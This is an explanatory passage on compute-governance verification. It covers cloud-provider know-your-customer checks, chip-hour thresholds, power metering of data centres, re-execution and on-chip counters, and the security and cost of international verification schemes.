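A domestic regulator could ask cloud providers to check their own customers. Providers already hold most of the necessary records. *Governing Through the Cloud*, as Ansari summarises it, lists the types of chip a customer uses, chip-hours, network layout, bandwidth and power draw. Providers collect this information for billing, fraud detection and improving their service, so the paper describes using it for oversight as highly feasible.

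Know-your-customer rules would add the customer's identity, since a cloud provider would have to find out who owns the company renting the chips, who runs it and what it intends to do. Banks have similar duties to prevent money laundering. The revoked US executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers of US providers.

Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. At 50% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes 5.6 million H100-hours. A customer renting 2,400 H100s would use half of those hours in seven weeks. The provider could then ask what the customer was training, without having seen any code or data.

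A power meter adds little to a cloud provider's count of its customers' compute use, because the provider already knows which servers it has rented out and for how long. It could help the provider judge whether a customer who claims to run inference is training instead. An independent meter is much more useful to an outside verifier, who can't assume the provider's records are accurate.

| Question | Provider checking a tenant | Outside verifier checking the provider |
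|---|---|---|
| Is a server in use? | Billing records usually suffice | A meter on the server can test the provider's answer |
| Are there undeclared servers? | The provider knows its own site | A site meter can reveal a large group |
| Is the work training? | Power patterns may help | Power patterns may help, but disguise is more likely |
| Who is the customer? | Identity checks | The provider's records, because power does not show it |

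Provider checks can miss a training run that a customer splits among several companies. Ansari cites a RAND analysis showing that BLOOM's training run, at 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could have been divided into 58 pieces of 10²² each. A provider that handled one piece would see a small customer. To recognise the whole run, providers would have to share information about identities and chip-hours. Ansari mentions the Financial Action Task Force, through which countries coordinate their rules against money laundering, as a model for sharing it across borders.

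Developers that own their data centres have no outside provider to check them. Some of the largest cloud companies also develop frontier models, so they would be reporting on themselves. Under an international agreement, the provider, its customers and the chip designer might all cooperate with their government to deceive the verifier. Baker and colleagues design their system for that case.

They also consider how to decide whether a provider or its tenant is to blame for a violation. A provider should normally notice large-scale misuse before an international verifier does. If it has a duty to report misuse and doesn't, that suggests it was involved. In a shared cloud, this inference would work better for violations visible in chip-hours than for those hidden inside a tenant's program.

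Re-execution would be more intrusive for tenants than metering, because the operator has to keep the data their programs used. Some AI companies promise certain customers to retain none of their data. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting small customers, letting large ones keep their own records, or deleting the data after a few days if no discrepancy appears. They estimate that storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of inference, so the main obstacle is confidentiality.

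### Cost, secrecy and the security of the meter

Most of the cost depends on where the meters go. A few standard meters can cover a site's main feeds, but the example site would need 1,000 to measure every server separately. Measuring each of its 8,000 GPUs precisely might require redesigning the servers to fit a sensor between each chip and its power supply. Baker and colleagues note that one sensor per AI chip worldwide would mean making and installing millions of devices. One per rack would be much cheaper but less accurate.

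According to Baker and colleagues, trusted counters inside the chips would make external power sensors unnecessary for estimating computation. But external meters could be added to chips already in use, while on-chip counters would take longer to deploy and could cost far more. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that suitable on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

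The verifier would have to make sure all the electricity passes through the meters. Inspectors would look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and seals and cameras would reveal any tampering with the equipment. Readings would also have to be frequent or come at unpredictable times, so an operator could not slow its chips just before each one.

The operator also has reason to distrust the meter, because a device installed by a rival government might contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use meters of the same simple, published design and oversee their manufacture. The operator could take apart a random sample of them. The meters would have no internet connection, and inspectors would read their records on site under supervision, as nuclear inspectors already do with some equipment.

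Power metering protects the operator's code better than re-execution because the meter never processes the code. The parties could limit what the readings reveal by analysing them on a computer that both have secured and releasing only the result of the check.

Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot programmes, then having expert teams try to defeat the system, and only then manufacturing at large scale. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted a related technology, confidential computing, with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Confidential computing lets several parties run an agreed program on data that they keep secret from one another, and the pilot used it for safety evaluations. Official rules on training compute still depend on what developers declare. In April 2026, Ansari reported that the EU, the US and the UK had relied on developers'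 figures, and that none had set up an independent technical way to check them.
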